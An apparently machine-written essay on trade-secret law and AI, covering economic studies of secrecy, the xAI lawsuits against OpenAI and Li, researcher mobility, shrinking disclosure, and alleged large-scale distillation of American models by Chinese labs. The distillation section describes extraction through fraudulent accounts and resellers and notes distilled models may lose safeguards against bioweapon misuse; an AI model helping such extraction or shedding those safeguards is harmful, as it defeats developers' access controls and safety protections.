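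This extra research would make up for only a small loss of spillovers. If computer companies do 3.1 percent more research but outsiders gain 27 percent less from each unit of it, as in Wang's patent estimate, outsiders gain about 25 percent less in total. They would be no worse off only if their gain from each unit fell by about 3 percent or less. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different samples and methods, but the gap between them is large.

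Ganglmair and Reimers simulated, rather than measured, later inventions that build on earlier ones. In the simulation, a stronger law leads to some additional inventions, which their owners always keep secret, and it also leads other inventors to hide what they would have patented. The 2019 version of the paper estimates that the UTSA's effect on the total value of inventions ranged from a 7 percent loss to an 8 percent gain, depending on how much research costs relative to its expected value. When projects are barely worth doing, protection leads to new ones, but when they are very profitable, companies would do them anyway and protection mostly hides the results.

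Training a frontier model is extremely expensive, but that alone does not place AI at the favourable end of this range, because the simulation measures cost relative to expected earnings. A billion-dollar training run counts as cheap if the developer expects to earn ten billion from it. The law's benefit depends mainly on whether developers would spend much less without it, which seems doubtful given how fiercely they compete. The simulation also counts only economic value, so an invention that causes accidents is worth as much as a safe one that sells equally well.

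Studies that did measure later research looked at restrictions other than trade-secret statutes. Ganglmair and Reimers cite work by Heidi Williams, who found that limits on access to human genome data reduced later research by 20 to 40 percent. They also cite Daniel Gross, who found that a Second World War policy of keeping certain patent applications secret slowed the spread of those technologies into products. These results show that withholding technical knowledge can significantly hinder later work.

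### Stopping an employee from taking a new job

The inevitable disclosure doctrine goes further than the usual rules against taking secrets. It lets an employer block a former employee from a new job that would "inevitably" require using the employer's secrets, even if the employee has taken no files and intends to keep quiet. In *Novell v. Timpanogos* (1998), a Utah court found that the defendants would inevitably draw on the secrets of Novell, a software company, unless the court barred them from the same business.

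Dogan and Slater's *The Long Shadow Of Inevitable Disclosure* describes the inevitable disclosure doctrine as unusually controversial and poorly understood. According to Written Description's *Contigiani, Barankay & Hsu on the Innovation Costs of Inevitable Disclosure Doctrine* (2018), California and many other states reject the doctrine, and the DTSA leaves the choice to the states.

Courts in some states accepted the doctrine, while courts in others did not. In *Trade secrets and innovation*, Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay (2018) used this difference to compare inventors before and after their state changed its position with American inventors whom the change did not affect. They conclude that the doctrine harms innovation, which they measure by counting patents and giving more weight to those that later patents cite more often.

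The results of Contigiani and colleagues best fit two explanations. Companies seem to have moved from patents to secrecy, and individual inventors may have had less reason to produce impressive patents once other employers found it harder to hire them. The second explanation has a plausible counterpart in AI, where a researcher's published papers help to attract job offers. Contigiani and colleagues found no support for the more obvious explanation, that inventors move less and so combine fewer ideas from different companies.

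If the shift to secrecy explains much of the decline, some of the "lost" innovation still happened but no longer appears in patent records. The evidence for a decline is also mixed. In *Secrecy and Patents*, Png reports that three studies, including an earlier version of this study, link the doctrine to either more patenting or less, depending on the sample and how they represent the law.

### After the federal act

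*Did the Defend Trade Secrets Act Spur the Reliance on Trade Secrets?* (Hussinger, 2026) compares industries instead of states because the DTSA took effect in every state at once. Hussinger, an economist at the University of Luxembourg, checks whether 7,590 listed companies mentioned trade secrets in their annual reports to the US securities regulator between 2011 and 2023. If the act mattered, mentions should have increased most in industries where they were already common.

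They did so in services but not in manufacturing. The coefficient for services is 0.23, which Hussinger describes as a 23 percent increase for a company in an average industry. But as the equation is written, the increase would be about 5 percentage points in an industry at the sample average, where 21 percent of companies had already declared secrets. It would be 23 points only in an industry where every company had.

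Companies that had never mentioned trade secrets also began mentioning them, especially in research-intensive manufacturing. For research-intensive services, which include software, the corresponding coefficient is 1.55 with a standard error of 2.80, too imprecise to show whether the same happened there. The sample also excludes private companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

Hussinger finds no effect on patent applications and treats this as a successful placebo test, because a law about secrets should not affect patenting. But in Png's model, companies choose between patents and secrets, so a stronger law should affect both. Perhaps the DTSA changed what companies wrote in their annual reports more than what they did, since lawyers who had read about the new federal statute might well have added a sentence about trade secrets.

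*Keeping Invention Confidential* (Cunningham and Kapacinskaite, 2025) examines the actual use of trade secrets in hydraulic fracturing, or fracking. Fracking companies pump fluid into rock to release oil and gas, and the recipe for the fluid affects how much comes out. Several states require companies to publish the ingredients of each well's fluid unless they can justify a trade-secret claim to the regulator. Cunningham and Kapacinskaite used these records for 47,500 wells from 2014 to 2018. They compared three states where trade-secret law had been relatively weak with four where it had been stronger, expecting the federal act to matter more in the states with weaker law.

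After the act, the share of wells with at least one secret ingredient rose from 25 to 73 percent in the states with weaker law and from 47 to 77 percent in the others. After adjusting for company, location, type of well and month, Cunningham and Kapacinskaite estimate that the share rose 22 percentage points more in the states with weaker law. Companies also began to use secret ingredients in categories where they had used none before, which suggests they were inventing as well as hiding. With only seven states, the standard errors are less reliable than usual, but the change is very large.

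The increase was 39 points where many rivals worked nearby and 19 points where few did. It was also larger where companies did less business with the customer who owned the well, and in states that enforced non-compete agreements less strictly. These patterns fit the idea that companies use their best methods more freely once they worry less about leaks. Like a training recipe, a fracking recipe is hard to work out from the product, and employees can take it to a competitor. But a fracking company has to take its fluid to a customer's site to use it, while an AI developer can train a model without showing outsiders the method.

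Companies are also going to court more. ABA Journal's *Record number of trade secret case filed in 2025, new report says* reports 1,500 federal cases, the highest count yet. Some of these would have gone to state courts before 2016, so the figure does not show how much the total has grown.

### Whether protection could increase spillovers

Fosfuri and Rønde's 2004 model gives the main theoretical reason to expect the opposite of Wang's result. In the model, companies in the same city can poach each other's engineers, so each has to pay its staff more to keep them. Stronger trade-secret protection reduces that extra pay, because an engineer who knows secrets is less valuable to a rival that could face damages for using them. Companies therefore have more reason to locate near each other.

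An example with invented numbers shows when a stricter law would increase spillovers. Suppose two companies would each learn $10 million worth of know-how by moving to the same city, but would have to pay $12 million more in wages. They stay apart and learn nothing. If a new law reduces the extra wages to $6 million and the learning to $8 million, they move together, and spillovers rise from nothing to $8 million each. If the law is so strict that they would learn only $5 million worth, they stay apart. If they were already neighbours because of, say, a nearby university, the law reduces their learning from $10 million to $8 million.

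So the law must deter poaching without stopping most of the learning, and companies must already be locating apart to avoid poaching. The evidence for the first condition is mixed. Wang's data on inventors suggest that the act discourages hiring, but Ganglmair and Reimers cite an earlier paper by Png in which the UTSA had no significant effect on inventors' mobility. The second condition does not fit AI well, since many leading American developers already work in or near San Francisco. For them, a stronger law would probably have an effect like that in the last case of the example.

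Protection might also encourage exchange between companies that stay where they are. Friedman, Landes and Posner, and later Mark Lemley, argued that companies with weak legal protection spend too much on guarding their secrets, and Lemley adds that protection makes owners more willing to share them. A company might also buy a competitor whose know-how it can no longer pick up for free. *Safeguarding Secrets, Shaping Acquisitions* (Arroyabe, Grimpe and Hussinger, 2025) finds that the UTSA made companies more likely to become takeover targets but harder for buyers to assess, especially foreign and distant buyers. An acquisition, however, passes knowledge to one new owner and not to the rest of the industry.

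### What the studies agree on, and the gap on safety

Studies of patents, fracking fluids and annual reports find that companies keep or claim more secrets when the law protects secrets better. The findings are much less consistent on whether stronger protection reduces invention overall, and there is only weak evidence that it works by keeping engineers in their jobs. A frontier AI developer that would hide its training methods under any law might respond less to stronger protection than the companies in these studies did.

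None of the studies measures safety knowledge separately. The nearest evidence comes from Cunningham and Kapacinskaite, who checked whether fracking companies used secrecy to conceal toxic ingredients. They found that 98.8 percent of wells had at least one toxic ingredient on their published lists. Wells with secret ingredients listed as many toxic ones as wells without, about six on average, and the companies did not start listing fewer after the DTSA. This is mildly reassuring, but the researchers could not see what the secret ingredients were, and a list of hazards is different from a method for preventing harm. The patent studies cannot isolate safety knowledge either, because a carmaker that published its brake designs and hid its engine designs would look the same in their totals as one that did the reverse.

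## Know-how that leaves with employees

An employee can take a training recipe to another company without copying a file. Suppose a researcher spends two years on reinforcement learning at one AI developer and then joins another. She remembers which practice tasks improved the model, roughly which settings worked, and which promising ideas wasted a month of computing time. She has also become better at the job, and she cannot leave that skill behind.

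The law protects secrets a departing employee has memorised as well as those she has copied, and the main difference is that taking a memorised secret is harder to prove. A download leaves a record of the time, the device and the file name, which a company can show to a judge within weeks, but a remembered training setting leaves no such record. The new employer may also have been using the same value already, or might have found it in its next round of experiments.

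A former employer must prove more against the new company than against the researcher. *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) explains that, under the DTSA, a company that hires from a rival is liable if it misappropriated a secret itself or encouraged the recruit to do so. It can also be liable for what the recruit does alone, but only if the recruit uses the secret as part of the new job and at least partly for the company's benefit, so it is not liable merely for hiring someone who still has stolen files at home.

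### California's rules on changing jobs

In many places an employer can avoid these problems of proof with a non-compete agreement, in which an employee promises not to work for a competitor for a set period after leaving. The employer then only has to show that the employee joined a competitor during that period. California law makes such agreements void, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. Confidentiality agreements remain valid there, but they don't restrict where people work.

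California's courts also reject the inevitable disclosure doctrine, which lets a court block a job change even without any theft. The trade-secret litigator Sarah Tishler (2026), in *XAI V. OpenAI*, traces this rejection to *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), in which a state appeal court refused to adopt the doctrine because it would turn an ordinary employment agreement into a non-compete. California's ban on non-competes would achieve little if an employer could get the same result from a judge by pointing to the similarity of the two jobs.

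OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, which doesn't enforce most non-compete agreements, so a researcher can leave one of them and immediately start similar work at another. In Britain, where Google DeepMind is based, Business Insider reported in 2025 that the company held some staff to non-competes of up to a year. Much of what a researcher knows about training can go out of date in that time, so a non-compete can help protect a company's training methods.

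### The case against OpenAI

The most direct test of these rules in AI was a lawsuit against OpenAI by xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded. Eight engineers and executives left xAI in quick succession in the summer of 2025, nearly all of them for OpenAI. On 24 September xAI sued in federal court in San Francisco, accusing OpenAI of targeting people who knew its source code and its "operational advantages in launching data centers", and of inducing them to break their confidentiality duties, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's xAI Accuses Rival OpenAI of Stealing Trade Secrets* (2025).

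Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint on 24 February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it. At this stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. Courthouse News' *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026) quotes her as finding that "allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself" were "notably absent". In her tentative views before the hearing, she had considered each of the eight departures, and none tied OpenAI to a theft.

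| Former xAI employee | What xAI alleged | Why this did not implicate OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Xuechen Li | Uploaded xAI's source code to a personal account while OpenAI was recruiting him, and revealed secrets in an interview presentation | He never worked at OpenAI, and nothing showed that it encouraged the upload or recognised any secrets |
| Jimmy Fraiture | Copied source code and a recording of Musk to a personal device about a month before starting at OpenAI | Nothing showed that he used either of them there |
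| A finance executive | Reacted with hostility when xAI asked for a certification on departure | People may be hostile to a former employer for many reasons |
| Two employees | Kept work chats on their own devices and later shared information with an outsider | The information may not have been a trade secret, and nothing showed that they shared it as part of their work for OpenAI |
| One employee | Tried to open an internal xAI document after joining OpenAI | The attempt failed |
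| Two employees | Left for OpenAI | xAI alleged no specific act |

Some evidence suggested that OpenAI had encouraged the taking of files, but it was weak. Li and Fraiture had both exchanged encrypted messages with the same OpenAI recruiter around the time they took the files. At about the time of one of Li's downloads, the recruiter had replied "nw!" to a message whose content xAI did not know. Judge Lin would not infer from this that OpenAI had asked for source code. She also declined to hold OpenAI responsible for files that Fraiture took before he started there, writing that a company would then risk liability whenever it unknowingly hired someone who had taken files when leaving a previous employer.

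xAI also tried a claim of unfair competition. In her tentative views, the judge was inclined to reject it because California's trade-secret statute displaces other civil claims over the same misappropriation. xAI had given no reason why hiring its staff was anticompetitive apart from the secrets they knew. Recruiting eight people from one rival in a few months is therefore not in itself a wrong that the rival can sue over.

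### Asking a recruit about past work

xAI asked for a six-month pause to gather evidence. Judge Lin refused, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026), because a company should investigate its claims before it sues. The amended complaint, filed in March, concentrated on the presentation that Li gave to OpenAI's engineers while he was still employed at xAI.

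This part of the case was about a training recipe. Li had worked on reinforcement learning and other late stages of training for Grok 4, and xAI said OpenAI was "lagging" in these areas. According to xAI, his slides covered the company's training recipes and checkpoints (saved versions of a model in training), which recipes had given the best results, the sources of problems in late training, and the company's training for model behaviour. If those allegations are accurate, the slides contained both the methods that worked and the negative know-how. They may also have contained something close to a safety technique, since developers use training for model behaviour to get a model to respond as they intend.

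Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the case for good on 15 June 2026 in her *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*. xAI argued that OpenAI must have known that a talk about Li's work would reveal secrets. She answered that asking candidates about past work is "a routine part of the hiring process", and that xAI had offered no facts showing that OpenAI asked for "proprietary methods". If the request alone counted as encouragement to steal, any employer that asked about a candidate's previous job could face a lawsuit.

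xAI also pointed out that the first slide carried the words "confidential material". To conclude that OpenAI's engineers knew they were hearing a trade secret, the judge would have had to assume that Li showed that slide or read the label aloud. She would also have had to assume that the engineers took the label to refer to xAI's information and not to Li's promise to keep the recruitment itself confidential, and that they could tell a trade secret from information that was merely sensitive. xAI had not filed the slides with the court, and it avoided alleging that Li had displayed them. The judge contrasted this with a biotechnology case in which the document bore its owner's name, the word "confidential" and the words "internal only", and in which the defendant was told not to show it to others.

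The claim would have failed even if xAI had proved knowledge, because xAI alleged only that OpenAI's engineers heard the secrets, and courts interpret "acquisition" under the DTSA to require active conduct. Applying what they heard could have counted as use, but xAI had no evidence that the engineers did so.

A job candidate whose entire project is secret can hardly give a useful technical talk about it without coming close to information their employer protects. The ruling gives the hiring company little reason to stop such talks and some reason not to ask exactly where the information comes from. But making every technical interview a liability risk looks worse, because developers would have to hire researchers without finding out what they can do, and California's protection of job changes would lose much of its practical value.

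The dismissal means that xAI could not describe, from the outside, anything OpenAI had done with the information, which leaves open whether OpenAI learned anything from xAI. Tishler considers this a recurring problem in AI cases. A company that steals a customer list has to contact the customers, but an outsider can hardly tell whether a stolen method went into a language model. The evidence is inside the defendant's systems, and the plaintiff gets access to them only if its complaint survives a motion to dismiss. heise online's *AI secrets* notes that SpaceX could still appeal after the June ruling, and xAI had hoped that its separate lawsuit against Li would turn up new evidence.

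### The case against Li

xAI sued Li in August 2025, a month before it sued OpenAI, and alleged that he had admitted taking secrets about Grok to bring with him, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) recounts. Li denies wrongdoing. This case began much better for xAI, because it had evidence of copied files.

On 2 September Judge Lin signed the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025). She gave Li three business days to hand over his devices and online accounts for up to 14 days, so that examiners could find and delete xAI's material. Until xAI confirmed that its information was gone, she also barred him from any generative-AI role at OpenAI or another competitor, and from discussing generative AI with their staff, suppliers or customers.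 The order was to expire on 7 October unless the court or the parties extended it.

The order was a severe restriction on an AI researcher in a state that does not enforce non-competes, but it depended on the copied files. Li could not lawfully use or disclose xAI's confidential information in any form, but once the copies were gone, he could have taken the job despite what he remembered. xAI would have had far less basis for such an order against a researcher who had copied nothing.

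OpenAI then withdrew its job offer. Tishler observes that this weakened xAI's other lawsuit, because OpenAI could not have used Li's knowledge through a job he never started. A company in xAI's position may have to choose between stopping a leak early and waiting until it can prove that a competitor benefited.

Li also came under criminal investigation. Tishler, in comments republished by her firm, Beck Reed Riden, explained that anything he said in the civil case could help the FBI, while his silence could count against him in the civil case. Li invoked his constitutional right not to answer when asked whether he had shared secrets with OpenAI, but Judge Lin held that his silence could not show what OpenAI knew. The civil suit against him was still pending in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), which mentions no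 criminal charge.

### Copied documents and criminal law

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Each espionage count carries a maximum of 15 years in prison. Federal prosecutors said he had uploaded more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account in 2022 and 2023, while secretly working with technology companies in China. He had pasted material into a notes program on his work laptop and saved it as PDF files, which made the copying harder to notice.

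The files described the chips, networks and software in the data centres where Google trains its models. They dealt more with this infrastructure than with training methods, so the case shows little about how courts would treat methods that an employee remembers. It does show how much a copy helps prosecutors, because the crime includes copying a secret without permission and with the required intent. They did not have to prove that anyone had built a competing system with the files. In its case against OpenAI, xAI failed to get past a similar gap between taking secrets and using them.

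### Other disputes between companies

Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees in July 2026 over trade secrets about consumer hardware. The Irish Times' *Apple sues OpenAI and two former employees for alleged theft* (2026) reports that Apple accused one of the employees of keeping a work laptop and using a login flaw to download dozens of confidential files. In August Apple said it had reason to believe that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, and it called this "misappropriation at the organizational level" (Law360, *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*). That accusation seems meant to connect the employees' conduct to the company that hired them, a connection missing from xAI's case.

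In April 2026 a federal judge in California ruled against the hiring side in a smaller dispute, between two companies that label data for AI developers. The defendants had allegedly obtained confidential information when they interviewed and then hired one of the plaintiff's employees. The judge granted a preliminary injunction ordering them not to use, disclose or destroy it, according to Mealey's' *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (2026). Collecting a competitor's secrets through job interviews is therefore legally risky, even though xAI could not show that OpenAI had used an interview for this purpose.

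Insiders may also try to get information they would never have learned in their own jobs. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that prosecutors have charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a device in an executive conference room to record confidential discussions of the company's technology. If the charge is true, this is ordinary espionage and has little to do with the freedom to change jobs.

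### How often people move, and whether lawsuits stop them

There are few public figures on how often employees move between frontier developers. The venture-capital firm SignalFire, which tracks careers through public profiles, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. The ratio for moves from Google DeepMind to Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1. SignalFire also found that 67 percent of OpenAI's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 80 percent at Anthropic. Many of those who left presumably went to start-ups, universities or companies outside AI, and the figures do not measure how much any of them knew about training. Still, if between a fifth and a third of recruits leave within two years, a training method that many employees understand will not stay inside one company for long.

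The ratios also suggest that know-how flows unevenly. A developer that hires eight engineers from a competitor for each one it loses to them learns more about the competitor's methods than it reveals about its own. Free movement may therefore widen the lead of the company researchers most want to join, as well as helping others catch up.

A threatened lawsuit could discourage hiring even if the trade secret's owner would lose in court. Li lost a job offer and had to surrender his devices before any court had decided whether he had done anything wrong. xAI's complaint also mentioned two of his former colleagues, although it alleged nothing specific against them. A researcher who follows such cases might well decide not to change jobs, and a small start-up might avoid hiring from a company known to sue. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that, according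 to lawyers, companies are turning to these suits against both competitors and former employees. OpenAI called xAI's request for a six-month pause an attempt to "bully" people who had left. Wang's inventor data, which link the UTSA to slightly fewer arrivals from peer companies, are weak evidence that the threat of a suit discourages hiring.

OpenAI made a similar accusation when it countersued Apple on 27 November 2026, saying that Apple was trying to intimidate employees who were considering other jobs. Apple denies this. OpenAI also said that 400 people had left Apple to join it so far, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026). Apple has accused at least 13 former employees, or about 3 percent of that number. Some people may have been deterred, since the count does not show how many moved after Apple sued or how many would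 have moved without the threat. But with so many departures, it is hard to believe that fear of a lawsuit keeps most people from leaving.

The threat probably affects how people leave more than whether they leave. A researcher can avoid most of the risk by copying nothing and returning the laptop, and a well-funded employer can reduce its own risk by telling recruits in writing to bring no documents. A researcher who takes these precautions still knows which approaches are promising and which are dead ends. The exact data proportions and settings are more likely to stay behind, because few people can remember them all and writing them down would create evidence. The new employer then has to repeat some experiments to find those values, but it can skip many of the ones that failed.

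In California, the law is therefore best at deterring people from copying files and companies from asking recruits to bring them. It leaves employees largely free to use their experience and judgement elsewhere, and in practice it does little to stop them using half-remembered details that are technically secret. Employees also take knowledge of how to make models safer with them. A researcher who knows why a method for training a model to refuse dangerous requests failed can use that understanding at the next company, even if the first one never publishes it. But sharing knowledge this way depends on who happens to change jobs, and the knowledge reaches only the company that hires them.

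## Know-how that spreads through papers, open models and model outputs

A company can learn from a competitor without hiring its employees. It can read the competitor's papers, train on the answers the competitor's model gives customers, or develop the same method after seeing that it works. Trade-secret law lets anyone use a published paper or an independent discovery, but how it applies to model answers is unsettled.

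### Fewer details in papers

In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, and competitors built on it freely. Google has since become more guarded. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers often had to convince several colleagues before publishing. According to a passage that Slashdot reproduced, one researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers now.

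The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reports that the newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who said the company wanted to protect its competitive edge. The blog post *On closed-door AI safety research* says former researchers also described caution about papers that might make Google's Gemini models look less capable or less safe than their rivals. Six months is a long delay in this field. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months, so competitors may already have found a method by the time DeepMind publishes it.

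*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an annual index compiled by academic researchers, scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, close to the 2023 average of 37.

Part of this fall comes from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) acknowledges that the researchers rewrote the questions and made several of them stricter. They also added four companies with low scores: DeepSeek with 32, Alibaba with 26, and xAI and Midjourney with 14 each. Without these four, the 2025 average would be about 49, so they account for nearly half of the drop. But most of the companies in both editions lost points too. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37, while Google's, Anthropic's and Amazon's fell by six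 or less. Only 30 percent of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74 percent a year earlier.

Developers scored much lower on the questions that bear most directly on training recipes than they did overall. These 34 questions cover what goes into a model, including its data, computing power and training methods. The average developer earned 9.2 points on them. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned at most three each, and Mistral and Midjourney earned none. About half of the companies described the stages of training and their objectives, fewer than in earlier editions. Only IBM released code that outsiders could use to train its model.

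Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits also discourage companies from describing their training data. A developer that fears being sued by authors has reason to hide its list of sources even if no competitor could profit from it.

Trade-secret law lets a company publish its own methods, and readers can use what they learn from the paper unless a patent covers it. The law influences the decision to publish indirectly, because publishing a method permanently ends its trade-secret protection. The direct restraint on publication is the company's own review process.

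A company can still disclose a good deal without giving away its trade secrets. Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) lists information that would be valuable to the government or the public, such as test results, the behaviour a developer is training for, and its reasons for thinking its precautions are sufficient. Toner, who leads a Georgetown University centre on technology and security and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, argues that this information overlaps very little with commercially important trade secrets, among which she counts training recipes, full datasets and details of a model's design.

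### Developers that publish their recipes

Anyone can download and adapt an open-weight model, but the weights don't show which data the developer chose or which experiments failed. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, probably the best-known open-weight developers of 2025, all scored in the bottom half of the transparency index.

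DeepSeek nevertheless described one part of its training in unusual detail. Its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) explains how the company turned an existing language model into one that reasons at length before answering. In the first experiment, R1-Zero, the model attempted problems in mathematics and programming, and a simple program rewarded correct answers in the right format. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent.

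R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek used four stages for the final model, R1:

1. It trained the model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning.
2. It applied reinforcement learning to problems with checkable answers.
3. It trained the model on about 800,000 examples, roughly three-quarters of which involved reasoning.
4. It applied reinforcement learning again, this time also rewarding helpful and harmless answers.

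The paper also gives the formula for the reinforcement-learning method and describes two approaches that failed. One scored each step of the model's reasoning instead of the final answer, and the other searched through many possible continuations, as chess programs do. Companies normally guard this kind of negative know-how, but DeepSeek published it. It did not release the training data or the full training code, so a competitor still had to assemble its own training problems and find settings that worked.

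The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, went further with Olmo 3 in November 2025. It released the data, the code and saved versions of the model from the different stages of training, so an outsider can repeat a stage or change one ingredient and see the effect. Mozilla also mentions a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code of its national model. Neither organisation depends on selling access to a model, so they have less to lose from such openness than OpenAI does.

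IBM sells its models, yet it earned all 34 points for disclosing what goes into them. It estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, with $4 million spent on processing data and $2 million each on searching for good settings, the final run of the main training stage, and later training and experiments. A competitor that already knew the settings could save most of the $2 million spent on the search, which gives some idea of what this part of a recipe is worth for a small model.

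Complete recipes therefore come from developers behind the frontier, while those nearer to it publish only parts. Even a partial publication can weaken a leader's trade-secret claims, and the leader can't stop a competitor from independently finding and publishing the same method. If OpenAI had privately discovered the same reinforcement-learning method as DeepSeek, it could no longer claim that method as a trade secret after DeepSeek's paper made it readily available.

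### What distillation transfers

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the version that Google researchers described in 2015, the student learns to match the probability that the teacher gives to each possible answer. The training program tries to minimise

loss = − Σ pₖ log qₖ

where pₖ is the teacher's probability for answer k and qₖ is the student's. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Suppose the teacher classifies a photograph as a cat with 70 percent probability, a lynx with 25 percent and a fox with 5 percent. An ordinary label would contain only the word "cat", but the three probabilities also carry the information that this animal looks more like a lynx than a fox.

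Customers of a commercial language model usually receive its text without the full set of probabilities. A competitor can still collect the model's answers to many questions and use them as training examples. Toner describes this as one common way to produce training data and notes that it is often legitimate. AI companies distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and academics distil commercial models for research.

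The DeepSeek paper includes a test of how much capability model outputs can transfer. DeepSeek took a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family and trained one copy directly with reinforcement learning, which scored 47.0 percent on the AIME. It trained another copy only on examples produced with R1, and that copy scored 72.6 percent. For a model of that size, learning from a stronger model's answers worked much better than repeating the method that had produced the stronger model.

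The second copy acquired R1's behaviour, including its way of breaking a problem into steps. R1's answers contained no record of the order of its training stages, the settings or the failed experiments. They also did not provide the chips, the software for running thousands of them together, or the engineers who keep a large training run from failing. Toner accordingly says that distillation can speed up or replace some phases of training but cannot be used to steal a whole model. A company that relied on distillation alone would also be unable to improve its model until a competitor released a better one.

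A student model learns more from written-out reasoning than from a bare answer, because it can imitate the intermediate steps. When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one motive.

The training recipe itself is more likely to leave with an employee or through a break-in. Toner notes that an algorithmic secret may be only a few sentences long. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. That was plainly improper, but it is much less clear whether collecting answers from a public service is improper too.

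Distillation may also spread capabilities without the original model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep protections against uses such as developing biological weapons. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making this argument, but it is plausible. A student model can learn to refuse dangerous requests if its training examples include refusals, but a developer collecting examples of good programming has little reason to include them.

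### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. According to Toner, OpenAI and Google also reported attempts by Chinese companies to distil their models. She told the Senate in April that there was strong evidence of the practice, but that public information did not show how much it had helped.

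In July the dispute turned to Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, accused the company of large-scale distillation from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness world record (华尔街见闻, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, in Chinese). Researchers also said the accusation lacked evidence, and some highlighted K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

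Xia's reply is a good answer to the claim that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's outputs, but a weaker answer to the claim that Moonshot used some of them. A company can add examples in the last stage of training, after months of other work, and two weeks might be enough for that.

On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint cybersecurity advisory accusing six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models. The six are Alibaba, StepFun, Z.AI and the three companies that Anthropic had already accused. The US agencies say the Chinese government was probably aware of the extraction. The companies allegedly reached the models through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of intermediaries that hid where the requests came from. Anthropic has since attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories, according to EconoTimes'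 *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*.

The agencies call distillation the "core" of the six companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement", inferring this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Their claim is much stronger than Toner's, which is that distillation is probably not even the main reason Chinese developers can follow American ones so quickly. The agencies may have evidence they have not published, but scale alone does not establish this. Billions of tokens are a tiny share of the trillions of words in a frontier model's training data, but the later stages of training use far less data. DeepSeek's third stage for R1 used about 800,000 examples, and the exchanges Anthropic reported would amount to twenty times as many, so distillation could matter a lot at that point.

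The dates in the advisory's account of DeepSeek are also inconsistent. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and an earlier model, V3. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek released the original R1 in January 2025, so outputs from those two models could have contributed only to later versions. DeepSeek may well have done some of the distillation, but the list is poor evidence about how it first obtained a reasoning model.

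China's commerce ministry rejected the advisory's accusations as groundless and without legal basis, described distillation as common industry practice, and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese developers, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The foreign ministry dismissed the claims as smears, as reported by Stan (2026) in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. The comparison with American companies leaves out whether the distillation was permitted. Many open-weight models have licences that allow distillation, whereas the terms of Claude and ChatGPT forbid customers from using either to build competing models.

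### Whether distillation breaks the law

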